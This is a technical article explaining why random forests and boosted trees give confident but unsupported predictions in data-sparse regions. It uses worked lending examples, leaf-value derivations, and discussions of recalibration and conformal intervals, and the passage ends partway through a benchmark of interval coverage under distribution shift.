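# Unsupported confident predictions from tree ensembles in data-sparse regions

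## Tree ensembles and the regions their training data miss

A tree ensemble is a predictive model made of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Random forests and boosted trees are the two common kinds. They learn from tables in which each row describes one case, with its feature values (a borrower's age and income, for instance) and an observed outcome (whether the borrower defaulted). A trained model returns a prediction for any set of feature values, even if the training table held nothing similar.

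Unsupported confident predictions matter most where people act on them. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced a widely used package for boosted trees, lists hazard risk prediction among the problems that winning competition entries had solved, and lenders and hospitals keep the same kind of tabular records. A loan officer who reads "97% likely to default" will normally assume that most similar borrowers defaulted. If there were no similar borrowers in the training data, the figure is a by-product of how the model extrapolates, and a refusal based on it has no evidence to support it.

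### Boxes that cover the whole input space

Suppose a tree asks whether income is at most 30,000 and, if it is not, whether age is at most 40. The tree has three end points, called leaves. On a chart with income on one axis and age on the other, they are three rectangles: low incomes at any age, higher incomes up to age 40, and higher incomes above 40. With more features the rectangles become boxes in more dimensions. Each box has one fixed output, which Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024), in *Why do Random Forests Work?*, write as the mean outcome of the training cases inside it:

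T(x) = (1 / n) × (sum of the outcomes yᵢ of the n training cases in the same leaf as x)

For a yes-or-no outcome coded 1 or 0, this mean is the share of the leaf's training cases coded 1. If 30 of a leaf's 40 training cases defaulted, every later case that lands in that leaf gets a predicted default probability of 75%.

The boxes cover every possible input, since every question has two possible answers and each answer leads to a leaf. They also cover far more space than the data do. According to *Decision Trees*, a manual page for the standard Python library scikit-learn, the usual algorithm considers thresholds midway between neighbouring observed values, so box walls lie in the empty space between cases. The outermost boxes have no outer wall. *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* (Wang, He and Hahn, 2022) therefore distinguishes the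 leaf's box from the smaller box that just encloses the training cases in it. An input inside the leaf's box but outside the smaller one gets the leaf's output, although it lies outside the range of the leaf's data.

A decision tree can make a fully confident prediction from only two training cases, as the first example in the scikit-learn manual shows. The cases are (0, 0) with class 0 and (1, 1) with class 1, and for the input (2, 2) the fitted tree returns class 1 with a probability of 100%. The tree separates the two cases with one split at 0.5, so every input above the split, even (2000, 2000), falls in the same leaf as (1, 1) and gets the same prediction. The probability is 100% because the only training case in that leaf has class 1.

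For the input (0, 1), a split on the first feature predicts class 0 with 100% confidence, while a split on the second feature predicts class 1, also with 100% confidence. Both splits fit the training data perfectly. Curth and colleagues use a similar two-case example to argue that the choice between such splits is random, so the prediction in the space between the cases is random too.

### Averaging trees and adding them

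A random forest makes use of this randomness. It grows many trees, each on a random resample of the training cases and with a random subset of the features on offer at each split, and averages their outputs. For B trees:

p(x) = (1 / B) × (T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + T_B(x))

The original random forest method counted the trees' votes, while scikit-learn averages their probabilities. If half the trees split on the first feature and half on the second, a forest returns 50% at (0, 1), which is sensible. Curth and colleagues show that this is a general tendency, and that forests often smooth more at new inputs than at training inputs. But the effect depends on the trees disagreeing. At (2, 2), either split leads to the same class, so the average stays at 100%.

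Boosted trees grow one after another, each fitted to the errors that the sum of the earlier trees still makes. In Chen and Guestrin's formulation the prediction is the sum of the values in the leaves that the input reaches, one leaf per tree:

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

For a yes-or-no outcome F is on the log-odds scale, where a probability p corresponds to ln(p / (1 − p)). The logistic function turns the sum back into a probability:

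p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−F(x)))

Software usually adds a constant starting value to F as well. Some values of the conversion:

| Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% |
| −1 | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% |
| 4 | 98.2% |
| 6 | 99.8% |

A forest averages its trees' probabilities, so its prediction can't exceed the highest leaf probability in its trees. A boosted model adds log-odds, so its prediction can be higher than that of any single leaf. For example, if an input reaches a leaf worth 73.1% in each of three trees, a forest returns 73.1%. In a boosted model, the same three leaves each have a log-odds value of 1, and their sum of 3 corresponds to a probability of 95.3%. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) states that constant leaf predictions stay within the range of the training outcomes,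 which is true for single trees and forests but not for sums of trees.

Boosting software does have a brake on leaves with few cases. Chen and Guestrin's formula for the value of a leaf, worked out for a yes-or-no outcome, is

w = (sum of (yᵢ − pᵢ)) / (sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + λ)

where pᵢ is the current prediction for training case i in the leaf and λ is a penalty that pulls the value towards zero. With λ = 1 and all current predictions at 50%, a leaf with ten cases, eight of them positive, gets 3 / 3.5 = 0.86, or about 70%. A leaf with a single positive case gets 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4, or about 60%. A second brake, shrinkage, then multiplies each new tree by a factor below 1 to leave room for later trees. Neither helps much with the problem at hand. The penalty depends on how many cases are in the leaf as a whole, and an empty corner of a well-filled leaf inherits the leaf's full value.

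### Beyond the range, and in the gaps

Extrapolation means predicting for an input that no nearby training case supports. It has two forms, and the more familiar is a feature value beyond the observed range. *Extrapolation is tough for trees!* (freerangestats.info, 2016) fitted four kinds of model to 100 simulated points along the line y = 3 + 0.3x, with a little noise and x up to about 100, then compared their predictions up to x = 150. Linear regression continued the line, but predictions from the random forest and the boosted trees levelled off near the highest y in the training data. A single tree fitted to the same points predicted 31 for every x above 84, while the line reaches 48 at x = 150.

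A tree ensemble's predictions are flat beyond the range of its training data because every split threshold lies between observed values. A value above the maximum therefore takes the same branch at every split as the maximum. If the oldest borrower in the training data was 70, the model gives a borrower of 95 the same prediction it would give the same person at 70. Whether that is bad depends on the task. Olivier (2018), in *Difference between linear model and tree-based regressor?*, a reply on the scikit-learn mailing list, points out that it can be a benefit, because a straight line extended far enough will predict negative ages or six stars out of five.

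The other form is a gap inside the observed range, where each feature value is familiar but the combination is not. A table of borrowers may include many 20-year-olds and many people with 30 years of employment, but no 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. *Predicting to new environments* (2012), a paper on models that map where species can live, warned that people tend to miss such combinations when they plot a model's behaviour. These combinations can be common. In *Here be dragons* (2014), Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber compared the climate data behind a model of an Australian shrub with climates around the world. Of 10,785 locations where every climate variable was within the range of the reference data, 6,617 had combinations that did not fit the correlations in those data, which a check of each variable's range would not have detected.

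Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show how a forest predicts where training data are sparse. They drew 200 points with two strongly correlated features, so the data lay in a band along the diagonal of a square and left two opposite corners nearly empty. The outcome depended only on the first feature. Within the band, the forest's predictions followed that feature, but in the nearly empty corners they also varied with the irrelevant second feature. Each tree filled the corner with a local average from one end of the band or the other, depending on the direction of its splits.

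A table with more than a few features normally has gaps. Dividing each feature into ten bins gives 10⁴ = 10,000 cells for four features, and a training set of 5,000 cases leaves at least half of them empty. Ten features give 10¹⁰, or ten billion, cells. Even if a million cases each fell in a different cell, they would occupy only one cell in 10,000, and real cases cluster, so they occupy fewer.

A prediction in an empty cell is not necessarily wrong, however, although there is no local evidence to check it against. Some combinations of features cannot occur, such as Hooker and Mentch's example of a pregnant man. Others differ from well-filled neighbours only in a feature that hardly matters. If the features act independently of one another, the model may also be right where it has no data.

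### Confidence and support

A prediction's confidence is easy to confuse with its support. Confidence is how far the output lies from 50% or, for a numerical prediction, how narrow its interval is. Support is the set of training cases near enough to the input to count as evidence. A prediction of 50% in a leaf with 5,000 cases all around the input has low confidence and ample support; given these features, the two outcomes are equally likely there. The 100% prediction at (2000, 2000) has the highest possible confidence and no support.

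Definitions of "near enough" differ. Wang and colleagues count an input as outside a leaf's data if any of its values falls outside the range of that feature in the leaf's training cases. Andonovikj and colleagues measure the input's distance from the centre of those cases, scaled by their spread and correlation, and set a cut-off. An input in an empty corner of the leaf's range passes the range test but may fail the distance test.

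Munson and Kegelmeyer (2012), in *Estimating Extrapolation Risk in Supervised Machine Learning*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, use a formula for extrapolation risk that makes the separation plain:

R(x) = u(x) / (u(x) + t(x))

Here t(x) is the density of the training distribution at x, and u(x) is the density if the same amount of data were spread evenly over the input space. The risk R is 1 where t(x) is zero, and 0.1 where t(x) is nine times u(x). The formula does not use the outcome, so R can be high or low at any level of confidence.

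They then tested whether the vote margin of a tree ensemble, meaning the gap between the two classes with the most votes, could stand in for R. They first trained an ensemble on *New York Times* articles from two categories and left a third, real estate, out of the training data. A low margin was worse than random guessing at identifying the real-estate articles in the test data, because the classifier did not use a feature that distinguished them. A separate model of where the training data lay did better. In a second test, on malware, the margin was better than the separate model at identifying the classifier's errors. Munson and Kegelmeyer guessed that most of those errors came from overlap between harmful and harmless files, which is a problem of confidence. Two tests are weak evidence for a general rule, but the results fit the definitions. A confidence measure can identify cases where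 the training data conflict, but there is no particular reason to expect it to identify cases where training data are absent.

### What a random test split measures

The standard way to test a model is to train it on a random part of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest. This gives almost no information about its predictions in regions the training data miss, because the test cases come from the same regions as the training cases.

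If none of 10,000 training cases falls in a region chosen in advance, the region probably holds less than 3 in 10,000 of the population, because a region with that share would have no training cases only about 5% of the time. At that share, a test set of 2,000 cases would contain 0.6 cases from the region on average, and usually none. Even if the model were wrong about every case there, its overall error rate would rise by no more than 0.03 percentage points.

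This holds for a region that the data source rarely reaches, but not for every empty cell in the ten-feature grid above. With ten billion cells, most test cases will land in a cell without a training case, often next to one that has several. A good test score is fair evidence about test cases that land close to training cases, but it stops being evidence when the inputs begin to come from somewhere else, such as a new district or applicants whom the lender used to turn away before they reached the table. Wang and colleagues describe this pattern for BART, a Bayesian model that also adds up trees, whose intervals are reliable when training and test data are interchangeable but much too narrow outside the training range.

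A split by date or place is a harder test than a random one. In the malware study, the training files dated from 2010 and the test files from 2011, and the share of malware rose from 45% to 79% between the two. Such a split still tests the model only in the regions where the later data fall.

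## Why contributions add up where no cases were observed

Suppose a lender records whether each borrower's debt is low or high and whether their rent is low or high, and has always turned away applicants with both high debt and high rent. The two features make four cells, one of which is empty:

| Debt | Rent | Cases | Defaults | Default rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 100 | 10 | 10% | −2.197 |
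| high | low | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.405 |
| low | high | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.405 |
| high | high | 0 | none | unknown | unknown |

If the lender fits boosted trees with one split each, the model gives borrowers with high debt and high rent a 95% probability of default, although no group in the table defaulted more than 60% of the time. Each tree uses only one feature, so their sum is a constant plus a contribution from debt and a contribution from rent. *Explanations of Machine Learning predictions* (2020) describes boosted one-split trees as an additive model.

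To match the three observed rates, the sum must be −2.197 when both features are low, and high debt and high rent must each add 0.405 − (−2.197) = 2.603. A borrower with high debt and high rent gets both contributions:

−2.197 + 2.603 + 2.603 = 3.01

Log-odds of 3.01 correspond to a probability of 95%. One high feature raises a borrower's odds from 1:9 to 3:2, a factor of 13.5. The model applies that factor a second time, giving odds of about 20:1.

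The 95% prediction is right if high debt and high rent each multiply the odds by 13.5 regardless of the other feature's value. If they are two signs of the same underlying problem, the true rate could be close to 60%. The table contains no evidence either way. Refitting the model to resampled data would not reveal this uncertainty, because every refit adds much the same two contributions.

The prediction for the empty cell also depends on the borrowers least like those it would contain, who have low debt and low rent. If only one of these 100 borrowers had defaulted instead of ten, the prediction would rise to 99.6%, even with both neighbouring cells still at 60%.

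### How boosting reaches the sum

Boosting builds up the contributions one tree at a time, and the value of each leaf follows from a short calculation. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual loss for a case is −ln p if the outcome is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if it is 0. If the case's log-odds change slightly, the loss changes at the rate g = p − y, and the second derivative is h = p(1 − p). Let G and H be the sums of g and h over the cases in a leaf. Adding w to the log-odds of all these cases changes their total loss by approximately

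G·w + ½·H·w²

XGBoost adds a penalty of ½·λ·w². The total is lowest where its derivative, G + (H + λ)·w, equals zero, which gives

w = −G / (H + λ)

This is the general form of Chen and Guestrin's leaf value. AMD's *Exploring XGBoost* derives it the same way, and *Embracing Uncertainty Flexibility* (2024) describes it as a single step of Newton's method, a standard technique for finding a minimum.

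In the lender's table, 130 of 300 borrowers defaulted, so the model starts at 43.3% for everyone, or log-odds of −0.27. The first tree can split on debt or on rent with equal benefit. Suppose it splits on debt, with λ = 1:

- The high-debt leaf has 100 cases and 60 defaults. G = 43.3 − 60 = −16.7 and H = 100 × 0.433 × 0.567 = 24.6, so w = 16.7 / 25.6 = +0.65.
- The low-debt leaf has 200 cases and 70 defaults. G = 86.7 − 70 = +16.7 and H = 49.1, so w = −16.7 / 50.1 = −0.33.

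The learning rate, or shrinkage factor, of 0.3 then reduces these values to +0.20 and −0.10. The remaining errors differ more by rent than by debt, so the second tree splits on rent and adds +0.23 for high rent and −0.11 for low rent. After two trees, the model predicts 38% for low debt and low rent, 45% and 46% for the two cells with one high feature, and 54% for the empty cell.

The empty cell already has the highest prediction because it received both increases, while each of its neighbours received one increase and one decrease. Boosting continues until G is close to zero in every leaf, which means the predicted number of defaults closely matches the observed number in each leaf. By then the model predicts default rates of 10%, 60% and 60% for the filled cells and 95% for the empty cell.

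### What deeper trees and forests do

A tree's depth is the largest number of splits between its top and a leaf. A tree of depth two that splits on debt first can then split the low-debt cases by rent, but not the high-debt cases, because all of them have low rent. The empty cell therefore stays in one leaf with the high-debt, low-rent cases, and the tree predicts their 60% default rate for it. A tree that splits on rent first puts the empty cell with the low-debt, high-rent cases, whose default rate is also 60%. So a single tree of depth two, a forest of such trees and a boosted sum of them all return about 60%.

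Even a forest of one-split trees predicts 60% for a borrower with high debt and high rent, because it averages the high-debt leaf and the high-rent leaf, which are both at 60%. For a borrower with high debt and low rent, it averages 60% and 35% to get 47.5%. The boosted model uses the same one-split trees but adds their contributions instead of averaging them, which is why its prediction exceeds 60%.

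An answer of 60% is no better supported, because it implies that high rent makes no difference once debt is high, and the table has no data on any borrower that would confirm this.

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) gives a similar example with continuous features, using 1,000 simulated cases. The outcome was 10x₁², plus 1 if x₂ was at least zero, plus a little noise, and no cases fell in the quadrant where both features were positive. A random forest's predictions in that quadrant still rose roughly in proportion to x₁². Most of the variation in the outcome came from x₁, so the trees probably split mainly on x₁ and based their predictions there on cases with similar x₁ and negative x₂. The predicted shape was correct in this simulation because the two features affected the outcome independently.

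Deeper boosted trees can still add up to an extreme prediction if more features are involved. Ki (2026), in the slides *What functions does XGBoost learn?*, gives the condition that every sum of one-split trees must meet when there are two features:

f(v₁, v₂) − f(u₁, v₂) − f(v₁, u₂) + f(u₁, u₂) = 0

Here u₁ and v₁ are any two values of the first feature, and u₂ and v₂ are any two values of the second. Three filled cells therefore determine the fourth. In *What Functions Does XGBoost Learn?*, the paper behind the slides, Ki and Guntuboyina (2026) state more generally that a sum of trees of depth s contains no interaction among more than s features.

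Take three yes-or-no features and trees of depth two. Suppose the default rate is 10% when no feature is high, 30% when one is high and 60% when two are high, and no case has all three high. The general condition gives the log-odds in the empty cell as

3 × 0.405 − 3 × (−0.847) + (−2.197) = 1.56

This is a probability of 83%, so any sum of depth-two trees that exactly matches the seven filled cells must predict 83% in the eighth.

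XGBoost's default depth limit is six. At that depth, the condition restricts only combinations of seven or more features, so it no longer determines a value for an empty corner of two features. Contributions can still accumulate there, because the splits on one path seldom include every feature that matters, and separate trees can shift the prediction in the same direction using different features. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) attributes a positive prediction in a region without positive cases to this kind of accumulation.

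### Why regularisation does not help

The penalty λ hardly affects the lender's model. In the first high-debt leaf it is added to H = 24.6, which lowers the leaf value from 0.68 to 0.65. Later trees make up the difference, because boosting keeps adding to a leaf until G is close to zero, whatever λ is. Likewise, a model with a lower learning rate needs more trees to reach the same sum.

Ki and Guntuboyina give a general reason why a penalty on squared leaf values does little to constrain a sum of trees. If a tree has one leaf with the value 1, its squared penalty is 1. Replacing that tree with K identical trees, each with a leaf value of 1/K, leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts the penalty to 1/K, which approaches zero as K grows. Ki and Guntuboyina therefore base their theory on an L1 penalty, which sums the absolute leaf values and does not shrink when one tree is split into many.

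An L1 penalty lowers the prediction for the empty cell, but it also lowers the predictions for the filled cells with high default rates. With a penalty of 10, the best fit makes each leaf's predicted number of defaults differ from the observed number by ten. The predicted default rates are then 30%, 50% and 50% for the filled cells and 70% for the empty cell. The empty cell still has the highest prediction, and the predictions for the three filled cells are now wrong.

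A minimum leaf size also fails, because the high-debt leaf and the high-rent leaf each contain 100 cases, all outside the empty cell. Any minimum up to 100 changes nothing, and a minimum of 101 rules out every split, so the model predicts 43.3% for everyone. XGBoost has a similar setting, a minimum for H, but its default is 1, and H starts at 24.6 in these leaves.

Early stopping ends training when the loss on held-out cases stops improving. The held-out borrowers come from the same three cells as the training borrowers, so this loss improves as the predictions for those cells approach the observed rates, and the prediction for the empty cell does not affect it.

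### Low predictions, and predictions outside the observed range

The same mechanism can produce a prediction that is too low. With the labels reversed, the three observed rates are 90%, 40% and 40%, and the model predicts 5% for the empty cell. A lender who uses the model to find safe borrowers would approve applicants in that cell first. The prediction overshoots only when both features' contributions push in the same direction. If one feature raises the risk and the other lowers it, they partly cancel, and the prediction falls between the rates of the two neighbouring cells.

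Numerical outcomes behave in the same way. Suppose the outcome is 0 for every case with both features low, 10 for every case with one feature high, and again no case has both high. With squared error, a learning rate of 1 and no penalty, each leaf value is the mean of the remaining errors in the leaf, and the predictions develop as follows:

| Trees | Both low | First high | Second high | Both high (empty) |
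|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 10 | 8.75 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 9.38 | 10 | 18.75 |
| Limit | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

From the second tree on, the model predicts a value for the empty cell that is higher than any outcome in the training data.

Boosted trees, at least, can predict values outside the range of the training outcomes, so the common claim that tree models cannot extrapolate is false if it means that predictions stay within that range. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) calls extrapolation beyond the training range of feature values a known limitation of tree models, and restricts test features to that range before prediction. This step makes no difference for XGBoost, whose predictions are already flat outside the feature range. It also doesn't help with an unfamiliar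 combination, because each feature value in the lender's empty cell is already within range.

This bound doesn't hold for boosted forests either, because they add up the predictions of several forests, each of which averages its own training values. In *Generalised Boosted Forests*, Ghosal and Hooker (2021) fit a constant, then a forest, then a second forest to the remaining errors, and add all three on the log-odds scale.

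In practice, a boosted model's predictions may still stay below the largest training value. *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate* (2026) calls this value an exact bound for a single tree but only an empirical ceiling for boosted trees. Its models, trained on individual time series, forecast the total of all the series, which in one data set was about eight times the largest single series. LightGBM and CatBoost predicted totals 30 to 50 times too low, and in one set of fits the highest prediction was 0.76 times the largest training value.

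The difference from the lender's table probably comes from the features. Measures of a series' size tend to rise together, so the largest training series already falls in the outermost leaves of most trees, and boosting has fitted the sum of those leaves to real outcomes. In the lender's table, no case falls in both the high-debt leaf and the high-rent leaf, so boosting has not fitted their sum to any outcome.

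### Thresholds in gaps and leaves without an outer wall

With continuous features, the edges of an empty region are partly arbitrary. Suppose the training data include incomes of 20,000 and 80,000 but none in between. According to Ki and Guntuboyina, XGBoost places thresholds at midpoints when the data set is small, here at 50,000, and at quantiles when it is large. They also prove that a threshold anywhere else in the gap would allow an equally good fit to the training data with no higher L1 penalty. Borrowers with incomes of 49,999 and 50,001 can therefore get very different predictions because of a convention in the software.

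A random forest does little to soften a jump like this. Its trees differ partly because each resample leaves out some cases. A tree trained without the borrower at 20,000 puts the threshold at 49,000, and one trained without the borrower at 80,000 puts it at 51,000. The forest's average changes gradually between about 49,000 and 51,000, but elsewhere in the gap it stays at the output of one side or the other. Forests smooth a gap much more when the trees can cross it by splitting on different features.

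The outermost leaves of a tree have no outer limit, so leaves from different trees can overlap far from the data. Suppose one tree in a boosted model has a leaf for debt above 40,000 and another has a leaf for rent above 2,000. The two leaves overlap wherever both conditions hold, however large the debt or rent. If no training case lies in that region, it is a continuous version of the lender's empty cell, and an applicant there with a debt of 4,000,000 gets the same 95% prediction as one just past both thresholds.

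Wang and colleagues and Andonovikj and colleagues both replace the leaves' constant outputs by attaching a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. In Andonovikj and colleagues' version, the prediction shifts gradually from the tree's usual output to that of the Gaussian process as an input moves away from the leaf's data, and far away it settles at a value chosen before training. The standard packages for forests and boosted trees use constants.

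### Thin regions and isolated cases

In a region with one or two training cases, the problem is instead that a forest may give those cases too much weight. Suppose one borrower defaulted, and the nearest other borrowers, some distance away, did not. Any given case has about a 63% chance of appearing in a resample of the training data. If the trees grow until every leaf is pure, each tree whose resample includes the defaulter puts that borrower in a leaf with a default rate of 100%. The other trees predict 0%, so the forest predicts about 63% at that point based on one case.

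The resulting peak is wider where the data are sparser. Leaf boundaries lie roughly halfway to the neighbouring cases, so a defaulter aged 60 whose nearest neighbours are 59 and 61 affects predictions between about 59.5 and 60.5. If the nearest neighbours are 40 and 90, the same defaulter affects predictions between about 50 and 75. At the edge of the data, the peak extends outward without limit.

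Barreñada, Dhiman, Boulesteix and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, found such peaks in three clinical datasets. They fitted forests of 500 deep trees and mapped the predicted probabilities over two continuous features, holding the other features fixed. Clusters of events in the training data produced broad areas of raised probability, and isolated events produced small local peaks. In the ovarian tumour data, events in sparse areas of the test set tended to lie away from these peaks.

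Each model's score is how often it picked out the right patient when given one from each outcome category. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.20, 0.33 and 0.25 on the three data sets.

| Data | Training cases | Forest, training | Forest, test | Regression, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian tumour type | 5,900 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Outcome of brain injury | 8,783 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
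| Type of stroke | 10,598 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

The forests' near-perfect training scores come largely from the peaks, since most training events have a peak of their own. The peaks no longer contribute to the score when new patients fall in different places.

To find out what drives this, Barreñada and colleagues simulated 48 kinds of data, which varied in the type and number of features, the correlation between them, the strength of the signal and how evenly it was spread over the features. They combined each kind with training sets of 200 or 4,000 cases and a minimum leaf size of 2 or 20. This made 192 scenarios, each with 1,000 simulated training sets. They tested every model on 100,000 new cases of the same kind and mainly measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

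The median training AUC was at least 0.97 except in scenarios with 4 yes-or-no features, or with 16 yes-or-no features and a minimum leaf size of 20. The loss on new cases was typically small, with the test AUC falling short of the best achievable value by a median of 0.025 and at most 0.13. The median shortfall was 0.036 in the 114 scenarios with a training AUC of 0.99 or more, compared with 0.013 in the others. A larger minimum leaf size generally improved the test AUC, and Barreñada and colleagues conclude that fully grown trees are a poor choice for estimating probabilities.

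They suggest that the peaks around isolated events do little harm because a new event seldom falls in exactly the same place. That is plausible for the average over 100,000 cases, which is what they measured, but the prediction for a patient who does fall on a peak may still be wrong. The study did not measure errors near isolated cases separately, and its simulated outcomes followed a logistic model without interactions, so it can't show how large those errors become when features interact.

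A minimum leaf size helps here, unlike in the lender's empty cell. With at least 20 cases per leaf, a lone defaulter among non-defaulters raises the leaf's default rate to 5% at most. When Barreñada and colleagues tuned the minimum on their clinical data, the best values were 8, 261 and 591 cases. XGBoost's minimum for H also helps in thin regions. A single case contributes at most 0.25, so under the default setting of 1 no leaf can hold just one case. But in a thin region, a larger leaf has to include cases from further away, so its prediction rests mostly on cases from elsewhere, much as in an empty region.

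### What the theory adds

Ki and Guntuboyina's main result is that the best sum of trees XGBoost could fit, under squared error and an L1 penalty, is also a best solution within a much larger class that includes smooth functions. For any function in that class, some sum of trees matches it at every training point and has no higher penalty. A smooth curve and a step function can therefore score equally on the training objective but differ between training points, and XGBoost returns a step function because it builds only step functions.

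They also prove that the error of such a fit can shrink at a rate close to n^(−2/3) as the number of cases n grows, almost regardless of the number of features. This helps explain why boosted trees do well on tables with many features. But the theorem averages error according to how often each kind of input occurs in the training population, so errors in a region where that population has no cases don't affect the result. The theorem also applies to the ideal solution of the training problem, and it is not known whether XGBoost's tree-by-tree procedure achieves the same rate.

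Curth and colleagues treat predictions as weighted sums of the training outcomes. When a tree or forest predicts a numerical outcome, the weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the prediction stays within the range of the training outcomes. The boosted prediction of 20 has some negative weights. It equals the mean of one neighbouring cell, plus the mean of the other, minus the mean of the cell with both features low. If every outcome in that last cell falls by 1, the prediction in the opposite corner rises by 1.

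They also turn the weights into an effective number of neighbours, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the lender's table, with 100 cases in each filled cell, a forest of depth-two trees has 100 effective neighbours in each of the two cells with one high feature. If half its trees split on debt first and half on rent first, it has 200 in the empty cell, because it averages both neighbouring cells. This matches Curth and colleagues' finding that forests smooth more at new inputs. A high number therefore doesn't show that the data support a prediction, since none of those 200 cases has both high debt and high rent.

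Arnould, Boyer and Scornet (2023), in *Is interpolation benign for random forest regression?*, study simplified forests whose trees split each cell in the middle along a randomly chosen feature, without using the data. If such a tree has as many leaves as there are training cases, about 37% of its leaves contain no case, and by convention these leaves predict zero. The paper proves that the error of a forest of trees this deep does not approach zero as the data grows, because the chance of landing in an empty leaf persists.

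One remedy is to predict for each input using only the trees in which it lands in a non-empty leaf. Arnould and colleagues show that the error vanishes as the data grow, provided the outcomes contain no noise. Another remedy is to average the outcomes of all training cases that share a leaf with the input in at least one tree. This also works with noisy outcomes if there are more than five features, although the error falls very slowly. Both results assume that inputs are spread evenly over the whole space, so that more data eventually fill any gap. They therefore don't cover a gap that remains because a lender turns certain applicants away.

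In ordinary forests and boosted trees, every split has training cases on both sides, so even an input with no training cases nearby reaches a leaf that contains some.

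## Whether the model's own uncertainty gives a warning

A tree classifier returns a probability, a tree regression model can return an interval, and a user can train several models and see whether they agree. These measures of uncertainty can all be accurate on data like the training data and still give no warning in a region with no training data.

### Predicted probabilities and recalibration

The predicted probability is misleading in the lender's empty cell. The boosted model predicts 95% for borrowers with high debt and high rent, which is further from 50% than any of its predictions for the filled cells, so a user who trusts confident predictions would trust this one most.

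Recalibration is the usual remedy for a classifier with unreliable probabilities. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the cases it scores at 70% turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. To recalibrate a model, the user compares its scores with outcomes on held-out cases and fits a function that converts each score into a corrected probability. The function's only input is the score, so two cases with the same score get the same correction even if one resembles thousands of training cases and the other resembles none.

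The held-out borrowers in the lender's example all have scores of 10% or 60%, and these scores are already correct. There are no outcomes for borrowers scored at 95%, so the correction there depends on the shape of the fitted function. A logistic curve fitted to the held-out cases leaves the score at 95%. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, usually extends its last step and lowers the score to 60%.

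With more features, there may be other borrowers for whom the training data supports a score of 95%. Suppose 400 such borrowers in the held-out data score 95% and 380 of them default. If four borrowers from a region with little or no training data also score 95% and only two default, the default rate for the whole group is 94.6%. The model still looks well calibrated, although its score for those four was far too high.

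### Quantile and conformal intervals

For numerical outcomes, some tree models predict a range instead of a single value. A quantile regression forest collects the outcomes of training cases that fall in the same leaves as the input and takes, for example, their 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. LightGBM can fit a separate boosted model for each quantile. NGBoost, another boosting method, fits the mean and spread of a normal distribution. These methods estimate how much outcomes vary among the training cases, but they don't account for the possibility that those cases may not be relevant to the input.

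Conformal prediction adds a coverage guarantee to prediction intervals. In its split form, the user trains a model on one part of the data and computes its absolute errors on another part, the calibration set. For 95% intervals from n calibration cases, the user sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up, as the cutoff. With 999 cases, this is the 950th error. Each new interval is the prediction plus or minus the cutoff.

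The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest. The argument works for any model, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the calibration cases and the new case carries no information.

The 95% coverage is an average over all new cases. If a region holds 0.1% of them, the intervals can miss every outcome there and still cover 95% overall, as long as they cover 95.1% elsewhere. If the lender begins to accept applicants it used to turn away, exchangeability fails and even the average coverage is no longer guaranteed.

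For a yes-or-no outcome, conformal prediction returns a set of labels, and in the lender's example that set has only one label where the data are missing. A common error score is one minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. In a large calibration set drawn equally from the three filled cells, about 30% of the scores are 0.1, 40% are 0.4, 27% are 0.6 and 3% are 0.9. The 95% cutoff is therefore 0.6, and the set contains every label with a predicted probability of at least 40%. Borrowers with one high feature get both labels, which reasonably reflects the uncertainty. An applicant with high debt and high rent gets only "default". If the true default rate in that cell is 60%, the set is wrong for 40% of such applicants.

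### How intervals perform outside the training data

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured how far the coverage of 95% intervals falls as test cases move away from the training data. They compared 12 methods on seven engineering data sets of 308 to 45,351 rows. The outcomes were concrete strength, heating load, power-plant output, the resistance of yacht hulls, wear in a ship's gas turbine, the remaining life of jet engines and carbon monoxide levels.

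Each data set had three tests of increasing severity. The mildest was a random split. In the middle one, training and test cases overlapped, but the test cases were skewed towards one end of a chosen variable, such as outdoor temperature. In the hardest test on five data sets, every test case lay beyond the training range of that variable. For the other two data sets, the hardest test used a new engine fault in one and a sensor's first winter in the other. Lawal and colleagues repeated every run with five random seeds and tuned each method on training data only.

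Five of the six tree-based methods always return an interval. Among these, the split conformal method used a LightGBM model, and conformalised quantile regression widened LightGBM's quantile intervals by a conformal cutoff. The table gives the average coverage of all five, with the hard heating-load test in the last column.

| Method | Random split | Overlapping shift | Hard shift | Heating load, hard shift |
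|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| LightGBM quantiles | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| NGBoost | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Split conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.04 |

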